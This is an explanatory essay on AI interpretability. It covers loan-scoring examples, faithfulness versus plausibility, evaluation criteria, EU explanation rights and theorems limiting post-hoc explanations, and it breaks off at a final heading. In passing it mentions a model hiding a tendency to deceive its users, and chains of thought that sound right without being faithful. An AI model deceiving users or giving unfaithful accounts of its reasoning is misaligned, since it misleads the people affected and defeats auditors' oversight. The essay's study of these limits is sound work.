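# Interpretable AI as a Research Goal: What It Would Require and How Far Current Work Has Come

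## Why neural networks are hard to explain

Interpretability is the study of what a trained AI model has learned and why it produces the outputs it does. The field exists because of how engineers make neural networks, the type of program behind today's language models and image recognisers. In ordinary software, a person wrote the instructions that lead to each result, and another person can read them. Nobody writes these instructions for a neural network. Developers choose its general layout, the data and a training procedure, which then adjusts the network's numbers a little at a time until the outputs score well. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares the work to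 growing a plant. The gardener picks the species and puts up the trellis, but the exact shape that grows is still hard to predict or explain.

Training adjusts numbers called weights. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The output is called the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with the input.

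Neural networks are hard to explain because even the people who own them lack a description of the calculations in terms a person could use. They can print every weight and activation, and with enough patience they could redo the calculations on paper. But a small loan-scoring network with 23 inputs and two layers of 100 neurons already has more than 12,000 weights, none of which is labelled "late payments", and large language models have billions of weights.

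### One refusal, two systems

Suppose a homeowner applies for a line of credit secured on the house, and the lender refuses. The lender uses a scorecard, which gives points for facts about the applicant and adds them up. As *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) explains, scorecards are linear models, so the sign of the points shows whether a fact raises or lowers the total, and their size shows by how much. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) observes that research on explaining loan refusals mostly assumes an unreadable model, while consumer lenders use readable scorecards that banking regulators have approved.

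Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, wrote an algorithm that finds accurate scorecards with small whole-number points. One of their examples uses data from the US credit-scoring company FICO. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, describe these data as about 10,000 real applications for home-equity credit, with 23 facts on each. "Default" means falling at least 90 days behind at some point in the first two years. The whole model has five lines:

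| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Date of last credit inquiry missing | −4 |
| Last credit inquiry 0 months ago (or date missing) | +2 |
| 12 or fewer satisfactory accounts | +2 |
| External risk estimate of 70 or less | +3 |
| External risk estimate of 79 or less | +3 |

A second table converts the total into a risk of default: 4 points mean 40.7%, 5 points 50%, 6 points 59.3%, 8 points 75.5% and 10 points 86.8%. (The percentages are high because half the records in the data are defaults, far more than in a normal loan book.) Suppose the homeowner had an inquiry this month, has 10 satisfactory accounts and has an external estimate of 68. The total is 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 10, so a lender that refuses everyone with a risk of 50% or above refuses this application. The homeowner can check the addition and see what would have changed the result. An older inquiry and three more satisfactory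 accounts would together lower the total to 6, which is still a refusal. An external estimate above 79 would alone lower it to 4, and the lender would not refuse the application.

This model is transparent because a person can read and follow its working without a second model to explain it. But one of its inputs, the external risk estimate, is itself a score from a credit bureau, and Chen and colleagues point out that the major agencies keep their calculations secret. Six of the homeowner's ten points come from this estimate, which the homeowner cannot check.

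The second lender feeds the same 23 facts into a neural network, which also returns a high risk. Printing the network's 12,000 weights would not help anyone understand the decision, so the lender runs a separate method on the finished network to list the "important" inputs. One popular method, LIME, fits a small readable model to the network's behaviour on inputs close to this applicant's. Another, SHAP, divides the gap between this applicant's score and a reference score among the inputs. It adds the inputs one at a time, in many different orders, and credits each with its average effect on the output. Either method gives the lender a list such as "late payments first, card balances second". That list is a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a decision produced after training by a separate method or by the model itself. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) says such an explanation "remains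 separate from the predictive model itself".

The separation matters because the list depends on choices made outside the network. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated credit records and a boosted-tree model, which adds up many small decision trees and is about as hard to read as a network. One refused applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of the available card credit. The paper first compares this applicant with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. Late payments contributed 1.87 units to a total gap of 1.76, and other facts, including card credit at −0.07, slightly reduced the gap. The paper then compares the applicant with narrow passers whose records the trees sorted in much the same way, all of whom also had late payments. In this comparison, card credit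 contributed the most, at 1.14, and late payments fell to 0.61.

Neither the applicant nor the model had changed, only the comparison group. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change in the reasons was large, but the top reason changed for 32% of the refused applicants in their simulation. Both lists of reasons are correct for their own comparison group, so a refusal letter that gives the "main reason" without naming the group is incomplete. US law allows more than one comparison. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the consumer finance regulator's official commentary on refusal notices, lets lenders compare an applicant with people who narrowly passed or with all applicants, and accepts other methods that give similar results.

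### Faithful and plausible

An explanation of a model's prediction can be plausible, meaning that it convinces a human reader, without being faithful, meaning that it describes the computation the model really performed. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. Its example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of how the model reached it. A convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on it.

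They also imagine a system that highlights words in a text to "explain" a model's answers. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights appear with correct answers, yet the highlights have no connection with how the model works. So the fact that users like an explanation, or even do better with it, is not evidence that it is faithful. People also can't judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone able to recognise a faithful account on sight would already understand the model.

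Jacovi and Goldberg also treat the label "interpretable by design" as a claim to test. The five-line scorecard is easy to test because a reader can add up the points and see whether the total matches. A list of the inputs that supposedly mattered to a network cannot be checked by addition, so researchers have to run experiments, such as deleting those inputs to see whether the output changes. Researchers have not agreed on what a good explanation needs besides faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg called the definitions of their day ad hoc. Still, it is reasonable to ask that a faithful explanation also be complete, stable, causally valid and understandable.

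### One decision or the whole model

A letter about one refusal is a local explanation, while an account of how the model handles applicants in general is a global one. The two can differ. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of a model in which income carries half the weight overall but credit history decides one particular application. The scorecard's table provides both explanations, since its lines are the global one and the homeowner's sum is the local one. With a network, a list of the inputs that mattered for one applicant may not apply to the next.

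European courts have not agreed on which type of explanation people are entitled to. Górski reports that an adviser to the EU's top court called for both in a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A Dutch appeal court and an Austrian federal court asked only for the overall weights. An applicant who receives only those might still not know why their application was rejected.

A statement about many cases can also be true of a model without describing how it works. Chen and colleagues built a tool that can show a refused applicant that the model predicted default for all 594 other past applicants whose credit accounts were on average less than 48 months old. That statement is accurate and useful, but they call it a summary because it reports a pattern in the model's predictions and is not meant to reproduce the calculation.

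### Causes and justifications

Someone who asks "why was I refused?" may want to know what produced the output or what would make it right. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, takes a similar distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who separates "how come?" from "what for?". Physics made planets round without anyone intending it, while ball bearings are round because a designer had a reason to make them so. Miller uses "justification" to mean grounds for thinking a decision good, which need not describe how the decision was reached.

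Górski thinks borrowers need a justification. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant rules and an argument connecting them, he argues, not a record of neurons firing. A list of weights gives most borrowers nothing they can act on. This is a fair criticism of much technical explanation, but a justification can be sound even if it does not describe what caused the decision. A bank might correctly write that the homeowner's income does not cover the repayments, even though the network's score came mostly from a proxy for race. Górski warns that seemingly neutral data can act as such a proxy.

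US rules require lenders to tell refused applicants what caused the decision. Under the CFPB commentary, the reasons in a refusal notice must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car was a main factor, the lender must name it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. Under the same commentary, the lender does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. A notice can therefore satisfy the law by naming the right inputs without describing how they led to the decision.

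### The vocabulary of a network's insides

Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens between a network's input and output, explaining the network's behaviour by its internal parts and how they interact. Barez and colleagues write that methods such as SHAP indicate which inputs matter to a result, but not how the network uses them from layer to layer.

A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that stands for something a person can name. In the simplest case, the pattern is a single neuron, and researchers found neurons in image models that respond to wheels or to cars. But Amodei recalls that the great majority of neurons in language models responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas.

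The leading hypothesis for why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated features is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A 100-dimensional space has room for only 100 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction, with some interference between features. Researchers still dispute how much of the mixing seen in neurons this explains.

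A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network, trained to represent the first network's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. Anthropic used one to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and Amodei suspects that even a small model holds a billion concepts or more. An explanation built on these features is post-hoc because the dictionary comes from a separate network fitted after the original was trained, and its faithfulness is as uncertain as that of any list of inputs.

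A *circuit* is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out one identifiable task. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

A *chain of thought* is the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. It is the most convenient explanation available because anyone can read it, but the model generates it the same way it generates any other text, and the answer does not have to depend on it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argued that the way language models were then trained favoured explanations of their own answers that sound right over faithful ones.

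### A short history

Researchers were studying what networks learn as early as the 1980s, but the modern work began with image recognition. Barez and colleagues begin their account in 2014, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made pictures of what the parts of an image network called AlexNet had learned to detect. The early layers detected edges, and the deeper ones detected more complex patterns. Saliency maps, from the same year, marked the pixels to which a network's output was most sensitive. LIME followed in 2016 and SHAP in 2017, and both work on many types of model, including those used to score loans. All three methods explain a model's output in terms of its inputs. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed studying an image network as a collection of features joined into circuits that a person could follow one by one. From about 2022 researchers applied this approach to language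 models, starting with small mechanisms such as the one that continues a repeated sequence. By mid-2024 they could use sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of weights, and in 2025 new methods traced the circuits behind a model's answer to a single question. Researchers have since divided between ambitious interpretability, which aims for a complete understanding of a network, and pragmatic interpretability, which aims for a partial understanding that solves a specific task. Many in both camps hope that understanding models will make them safer, but Barez and colleagues, writing in late 2026, describe this assumption as largely untested.

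## What a truly interpretable model would have to provide

Researchers need to decide what counts as understanding a model before they can test whether understanding it makes it safer. Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers regularly called their models interpretable without defining the word, and meant several different things by it. Lipton sorted these meanings into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from it.

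### Three kinds of transparency

A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every step of the calculation in a reasonable time. The five-line scorecard for home-equity loans is simulatable, but the network with 12,000 weights is not. Lipton argues that no family of models is automatically simulatable. A scorecard with thousands of lines, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a small neural network. With trees, it also matters whether someone wants to follow one decision or the whole model. An applicant's path through a huge tree may take only ten steps, so the applicant could check that decision by hand even though nobody could take in the entire tree.

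A model is *decomposable* if each input, weight and calculation has a meaning that a person can grasp. The scorecard does not meet this standard, because more than half of the homeowner's points came from a credit bureau's secret score. A clearly labeled weight can also mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who reads a positive weight on its own could conclude that vaccines cause flu.

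*Algorithmic transparency*, in Lipton's sense, concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a single solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, but they have no such guarantee for modern neural networks. The term has since shifted, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses it for models whose mathematical process from input to output can be inspected. This later sense is closer to what a refused applicant cares about, which is how the finished model reached its result.

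Lipton points out that people have none of these three properties. They explain their decisions afterwards, possibly through a mental process separate from the one that made the decision. A developer can likewise add post-hoc explanations to an opaque model without losing any accuracy, but adjusting them until users are satisfied may produce explanations that are plausible yet misleading. Lipton compares this to hiring and college admissions, where officials have cited "leadership" or "originality" in explanations that hid racial or gender discrimination. A developer can demonstrate directly that a model is transparent, but in Lipton's view, anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation should state its purpose and give evidence that it serves that purpose.

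### Evidence from people and evidence from measurements

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe three levels of testing that could provide that evidence. In an *application-grounded* test, experts use the explanation in their actual work. Loan officers might review the second lender's refusals with its list of important inputs, and the experimenter would count how many wrong refusals they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend also testing explanations written by other people, as a baseline. Application-grounded tests are the most convincing of the three kinds and the most expensive. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, reports that researchers in that area rarely run them.

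A *human-grounded* test uses a simpler task, often with members of the public. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they work out what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. A *functionally-grounded* test involves no people. The researcher measures a stand-in for quality, such as the number of rules in a model, assuming that fewer rules are easier to follow. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate after experiments with people have supported the stand-in.

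None of these levels guarantees that an explanation is faithful. People's ratings show only whether it is plausible. Forward simulation is better, because the experimenter can compare each prediction with the model's real output. But using it to test faithfulness means assuming that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found this assumption beneath much of the literature, but it is doubtful. If poorer applicants all live in the same few districts, one network could refuse them for their income and another for their postcode, and an explanation that mentions only income would predict both networks equally well. Their *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, because persuading people is a goal of the explainer rather than a property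 of the explanation.

### The five requirements

Barez and colleagues developed a framework for judging explanations of a network's internal workings, with one dimension for each of the five requirements. They proposed it because each type of method had its own tests, and researchers often reported only the examples where their method did well.

Most of the measures depend on the same basic experiment, in which the researcher removes one part of the network and records how much performance falls. Removing a part means replacing its activations with reference values, such as zeros or averages, while the rest of the network runs as usual.

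| An explanation should be | Question | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Do the scores given to the parts match the real effects of removing them? | Correlation between scores and measured effects |
| Complete | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Share of inputs on which removing the named parts has a noticeable effect; loss recovered |
| Stable | Does the result survive a new random seed or a rewording of the input? | Overlap between the results of different runs |
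| Causally valid | Are the named parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost without them; performance kept with only them; effect on other behaviours |
| Understandable | Do people understand the model better with the explanation? | Correct predictions with the explanation, minus correct predictions without it |

An explanation can pass any four of these and fail the fifth. Suppose a network refuses loans using two internal parts, one that responds to late payments and one that responds to card balances. A researcher correctly identifies both, but attributes 80% of the effect to late payments when card balances have the larger effect. The two parts still account for every refusal, removing them still stops the refusals, every run gives the same answer and anyone can read it. Yet the explanation is not *faithful*, and an applicant who relied on it would fix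 the wrong problem. Checking whether the scores correlate with the true effects does not catch every such error, because scores that were all ten times too large would still correlate perfectly. Barez and colleagues therefore also measure the average size of the error. Even exact scores show only how much each part matters, and a fully faithful account would also describe how the parts work together.

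Suppose that 19 out of 20 refusals result from payment history and the other one from the applicant's postcode. A description of only the payment-history mechanism would not be *complete*, and it would leave out the applicants who may be suffering discrimination. It could still be faithful, stable and easy to follow, and it could do well on causal validity because the scores for necessity and sufficiency are averages over many applicants. Counting the inputs on which the named parts matter would reveal the gap, provided the researcher included some applicants who were refused because of their postcode.

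*Stability* is a particular worry with sparse autoencoders. If a researcher trains two of them on the same network, changing only the random seed, the features in one dictionary may have no close match in the other. The researcher then cannot say which features the network has, even if each dictionary passes every other test. Researchers can also check stability by rewording the input. If removing a part of the network lowers performance by 2 points with one wording of a question and raises it by 2 points with another, the framework's consistency score is 0, whereas equal effects would give a score of 1.

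A part of a model can matter greatly to a behaviour without being specific to it, and an explanation that assigns the behaviour to that part is then not *causally valid*. Imagine that removing some neurons from a language model lowers its accuracy at arithmetic by 10 points, and a researcher labels them "the arithmetic neurons". The effect is real and appears on every sum in every run, and the label is easy to understand. But removing the same neurons also lowers accuracy by 10 points each in translation, spelling and chess. The framework's measure of specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on all the behaviours tested, which here is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. The neurons probably do something that all four tasks depend on. Barez and colleagues also recommend removing random parts of the same size, to check whether removing the chosen ones has an unusual effect.

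A full record of every weight and calculation in a network is correct, omits nothing, is the same every time and predicts the result of any intervention. It fails only the last requirement, that people can understand it. One test of understanding is how much an explanation helps people predict the network's decisions. If they guess correctly 60% of the time without the explanation and 75% of the time with it, the gain is 15 points. The full record would produce a gain close to zero. The result also depends on who takes the test, because an explanation may be clear to an interpretability researcher and unclear to an expert in the subject, or the reverse, as Barez and colleagues note.

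The framework doesn't set a score a model must reach to count as interpretable. Barez and colleagues concede that any threshold may lack a theoretical basis, that other measures may suit some cases better, and that testing all five dimensions can take too many resources for large studies. Jacovi and Goldberg had already called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They argue that any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a critic can always find an input on which the two differ. They recommend asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a certain task or range of inputs. Theorists have also proved that no method can meet some of these requirements in general. A truly interpretable model would do well on all five dimensions at once, and how well it needs to do depends on how people will use the explanation.

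### What a score of 95% can hide

Loss recovered is one of the measures of completeness, and researchers use it to test sparse autoencoders. *Loss* is the error that training tries to reduce. In a language model, it is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0. A researcher removes the activations of one layer, and the loss jumps to 8.0. The researcher then replaces them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and the loss falls to 2.3. The loss recovered is

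(8.0 − 2.3) ÷ (8.0 − 2.0) = 5.7 ÷ 6.0 = 95%.

The score depends heavily on how much damage the removal did, so it doesn't mean that the reconstruction preserved 95% of what the model can do. Setting a whole layer to zero can damage a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If the researcher had replaced the layer's activations with their averages instead, and the loss had risen only to 4.0, the same reconstruction would have scored 1.7 ÷ 2.0, or 85%.

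Loss is also logarithmic, so a small rise can mean a substantial drop in performance. In the usual units, a loss of 2.0 means the model typically gives the correct next word a probability of about 13.5%. At 2.3 this falls to about 10%, so the "missing 5%" has cut the typical probability by about a quarter.

The most serious problem is that loss is an average over all words. Much of any text is easy to predict, and the reconstruction might not change the loss on those words. The whole rise of 0.3 could then come from one word in twenty, where the loss would rise by 6.0 and the correct word would become about 400 times less likely. If those words are the answers to sums or the names of drugs, the altered model has practically lost arithmetic or pharmacology but still scores 95%. To find out whether this has happened, researchers must test the altered model on those skills directly.

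### Usefulness as a rival test

Some researchers think the field should pay more attention to what people can do with an explanation. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging research by its *actionability*, meaning how far its findings lead people to make decisions they otherwise wouldn't, in service of a goal outside interpretability. It rates work on how concrete the proposed action is and how well the researchers have tested it. A method shown to delete an unwanted behaviour rates far higher on both than a remark that a finding "could inform safety research".

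They also want interpretability methods to compete with ordinary alternatives, such as rewording the prompt or training the model a little further. On the AxBench benchmark, those two alternatives often changed a language model's behaviour more effectively than interpretability methods did. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who found the work insufficiently actionable.

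There is a good case for judging interpretability methods by their practical usefulness. Researchers who compare their methods only with one another can report progress for years without anyone else benefiting, and a method that works in practice has at least passed a test on the real model. A method can also be useful without explaining the model completely. For example, Orgad and colleagues cite a study that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to human grandmasters.

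But a useful account may still be false, so usefulness alone is weak evidence that a method's explanations are true, even if it is a good reason to adopt the method. Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights are one such account, and their users would have no warning if sensible-looking words stopped appearing with correct answers. Similarly, steering a model by adding a pattern to its activations may reliably change its behaviour even if the model never uses that pattern without the intervention. Orgad and colleagues accept part of this objection, because their criteria include tests of faithfulness and specificity, and they treat understandability as separate from faithfulness. They also agree that exploratory research without an immediate use has value, so the disagreement is mostly about priorities.

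### What the applicant, the engineer and the safety auditor need

People can do without explanations when a system's errors have no serious consequences or when long experience has shown that the system works. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of machines that sort mail by postal code. When people do need explanations, they differ in what they want to know, how much time they have and how much they already understand.

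An applicant refused a loan needs the reasons for that decision in plain language, but doesn't need an account of the rest of the model. The reasons must be faithful to how the model reached the decision, or the applicant may spend a year fixing something irrelevant. Lipton adds that an explanation should help people contest a decision, which requires reasons specific enough to be proved wrong and a way to change the decision when they are.

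An engineer repairing a model has hours to spend and can cope with technical terms. The engineer most needs causal validity, especially specificity, to remove one fault without creating others. But a technical answer can still be unhelpful. Orgad and colleagues complain that current methods for finding circuits give developers results like "layers 7 and 9 interact together", which are too vague to guide a repair.

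The safety auditor has the hardest job, which is to show that a model lacks something, such as a hidden tendency to deceive its users. A faithful and readable account of most of the model is not enough, because the dangerous behaviour could be in the rest. Completeness and stability matter most here, and a score of 95% may be of very little use. Orgad and colleagues suggest that auditors and policymakers need summaries of the whole system. Such summaries may be enough to check compliance with a rule, but not to find behaviour that nobody knew to look for. Orgad and colleagues describe verifying that a model has no dangerous mechanisms as a largely unsolved problem, even when the weights are public.

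### What European law requires

The law requires less than this. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman, "CK", whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Information that Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Vienna court that referred the case said there were clear signs that this information was incorrect.

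The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so a company cannot comply by handing over a formula or a detailed list of every step, and it cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The full printout of a network would therefore fail. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result.

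The ruling sets no test of completeness or stability, and it gives people little means of checking what a company tells them. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed giving CK the formula, her value on each factor and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could verify her own score. The Court of Justice did not require this. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

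Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right, for people seriously affected by a decision that rests on the output of a high-risk AI system. They can ask whoever used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the final choice. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

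The EU changed the Act's timetable in July 2026. Under the amended text, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply to uses such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027, and it is unclear whether a refused applicant can rely on Article 86 before then. In May, Smith (*First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, 2026) reported that two cases before the Court of Justice invoked the article, but argued that neither could yet succeed on that basis. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules for them apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A private lender that keeps an older scoring model may therefore owe applicants no explanation under Article 86 even after December 2027, although the GDPR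 right would remain.

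## What theory shows about explaining a finished model

European law requires companies to explain the procedure they actually applied to a person's data. Whether a separate explanation can do this for a neural network is partly a mathematical question. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong" somewhere. An explanation that reproduced everything the model computes would equal the model, so a lender could use it instead of the network. If the lender still needs the network, the explanation must differ from it for some applicants.

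Suppose a lender's network has decided 100,000 applications, and a short list of rules meant to explain it gives the same answer for 95% of them. The rules misdescribe the other 5,000 decisions. The lender can find those by comparing the two sets of answers, but an applicant who sees only the rules cannot tell whether the rules match the network's decision in their case. Even for the 95,000 matching decisions, the rules may not reflect the network's reasons, because two models can reach the same answer for different reasons.

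Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again after leaving prison. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the US data, so a second model that uses race could match the first model's predictions fairly well. Someone who treated the second model as an explanation could then wrongly conclude that the first rates a person high-risk because they are black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use. ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may use race only indirectly, through age and criminal history, although its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin recommends using transparent models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque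 ones.

An explanation can leave out detail without being false, provided it makes no claim about what it leaves out. For example, if a program puts applicants in order of income, the statement "It sorts them by income" is true for every possible list, even though it omits the sorting method and could not replace the program. Rudin's argument that every explanation must be wrong works against a second model that gives an answer for every applicant, because each answer is a claim. It works less well against a description of the general method. But few descriptions of real networks are as exact as the one about sorting, and readers often draw conclusions that the descriptions do not support.

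### What a list of important inputs can hide

A refused applicant who sees "credit score: +20" will probably conclude that a higher score would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this conclusion can be no better than a guess. The theorem covers SHAP, Integrated Gradients (a similar method for neural networks) and any other method with two properties. The first is what the paper calls completeness, which means that the credits given to the inputs add up to the gap between the model's output for this applicant and its average output for a reference group. This is much narrower than the completeness listed among the five requirements. The second is linearity, which means that if a model only adds up separate functions of each input, the credit for an input depends only on that input's function.

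In an invented example of the problem, two models estimate an applicant's chance of approval from the credit score alone. The applicant's score is 650. Half the reference group have a score of 500, and the other half have 800.

| Credit score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20% | 30% |
| 640 | 58% | 62% |
| 650 (the applicant) | 60% | 60% |
| 660 | 62% | 58% |
| 800 | 60% | 50% |

The reference group averages 40% under both models, so the credit score's contribution is 60 − 40 = +20 percentage points in both. But raising the score by ten points would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. The contribution compares the applicant with people who have scores of 500 and 800, while the applicant wants to know what happens near 650.

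The general theorem treats the applicant's question as a test between two hypotheses, such as "raising the score helps" and "raising the score hurts". The user may apply any rule to the list of contributions. Specificity is the chance that the rule accepts the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that it accepts the second when that is true, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

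specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A user who ignores the list and tosses a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can do better than a coin toss in the worst case.

The theorem assumes that the reference group includes values outside the range the user is asking about, and that the type of model is flexible enough to behave differently inside and outside that range. Neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models like the five-line scorecard are not, and SHAP describes those correctly. The theorem also doesn't apply to the gradient, a simpler method that uses the slope of the model's output at the applicant's own data. The gradient reliably shows the effect of a sufficiently small change because it ignores the reference group.

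The failures also occur in ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, in a family of simple curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the contribution is wrong for between a quarter and a half of the curves under certain conditions. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance at finding which way to change an input, or whether the input mattered locally. Gradients and LIME could do better on tabular data, but no method beat chance on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then running the model many times. For example, a lender can enter the same application with scores of 660, 670 and 700 and report what the network returns.

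*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit. When inputs carry nearly the same information, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose a lender trains a network twice and gets two equally accurate versions, but one relies more on income and the other more on the applicant's postcode. A faithful ranking must put income first for one version and postcode first for the other. A stable ranking must give the same order for both. A complete ranking has no ties, so it must put one of the two inputs first. The proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it in the proof language Lean.

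The lender therefore has to give up one of the three, and the obvious choice is to report a tie between income and postcode. Without a tie, the explanation can give very different amounts of credit to two nearly interchangeable inputs. In an idealised analysis of boosted trees, one of two inputs with a correlation of ρ receives 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, which is more than five times as much at a correlation of 0.9 and about fifty times as much at 0.99.

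### Two recipes for the same answer

A description of a network's internal steps might seem to avoid these problems. But different steps can produce the same outputs, and then watching the outputs will never reveal which steps a network uses. A simple example is "exclusive or", or XOR, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. One recipe for it is "(A or B) and not (A and B)", and another is "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". With 1 for true and 0 for false, they give:

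| A | B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | Answer from either recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The recipes agree on all four possible inputs and differ only in their intermediate steps. To tell them apart, a researcher must look at and change what happens inside the model.

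Two neurons are enough for either recipe. In network 1, one neuron computes A + B and the other A + B − 1, and both turn negative results into zero. The output is the first activation minus twice the second. In network 2, one neuron computes A − B and the other B − A, again with negatives set to zero, and the output is their sum. A researcher can tell the networks apart by running each with A true and B false, but replacing the first neuron's activation with its value from a run where only B is true. In network 1, that value is 1 in both runs, so the output stays at 1. In network 2, the replacement changes the activation from 1 to 0, and the output also changes from 1 to 0.

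Even then, the evidence can fit more than one interpretation, and the choice between them depends partly on how the researcher translates numbers into words. The first neuron of network 1 has an activation of 2 when both statements are true. It could represent "A or B", if any positive number counts as true, or it could represent how many of the two statements are true. If the researcher sets the second neuron to zero while both statements are true, the output becomes 2. This fits the counting interpretation exactly, but it fits "A or B" only if an output of 2 also counts as true.

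Statisticians call an explanation non-identifiable when the evidence fits other explanations equally well. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) reports that Méloux and colleagues found this problem in 2025 for both main ways of explaining a network's internals. Some researchers propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network, while others find a circuit and then interpret it. Either way, one circuit can fit several algorithms, and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

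Sun and Toneva propose the easier question of whether two networks use the same algorithm, whatever it is. They make many variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour, then check whether the activations differ systematically between the two sets of variants. A score of 1 means they cannot tell the networks apart this way, and 0 means they always can.

They tested the method on networks whose algorithms they had chosen themselves. The task was to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six algorithms sort the list, and two use counting to detect duplicates. They made 100 variants of each, and all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. The average score was 0.43 for pairs of sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 for a sorting algorithm paired with a counting one. The method also separated two families of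 language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on a task where earlier researchers had found different circuits. The average score was 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

So researchers can sometimes gather evidence that distinguishes algorithms with nearly identical outputs. But the method assumes that if two networks use the same algorithm, a linear transformation, such as a rotation or stretch, can convert one network's activations into the other's. Without some assumption of this kind, tests of internal explanations cannot rule out any explanation.

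### When every algorithm fits

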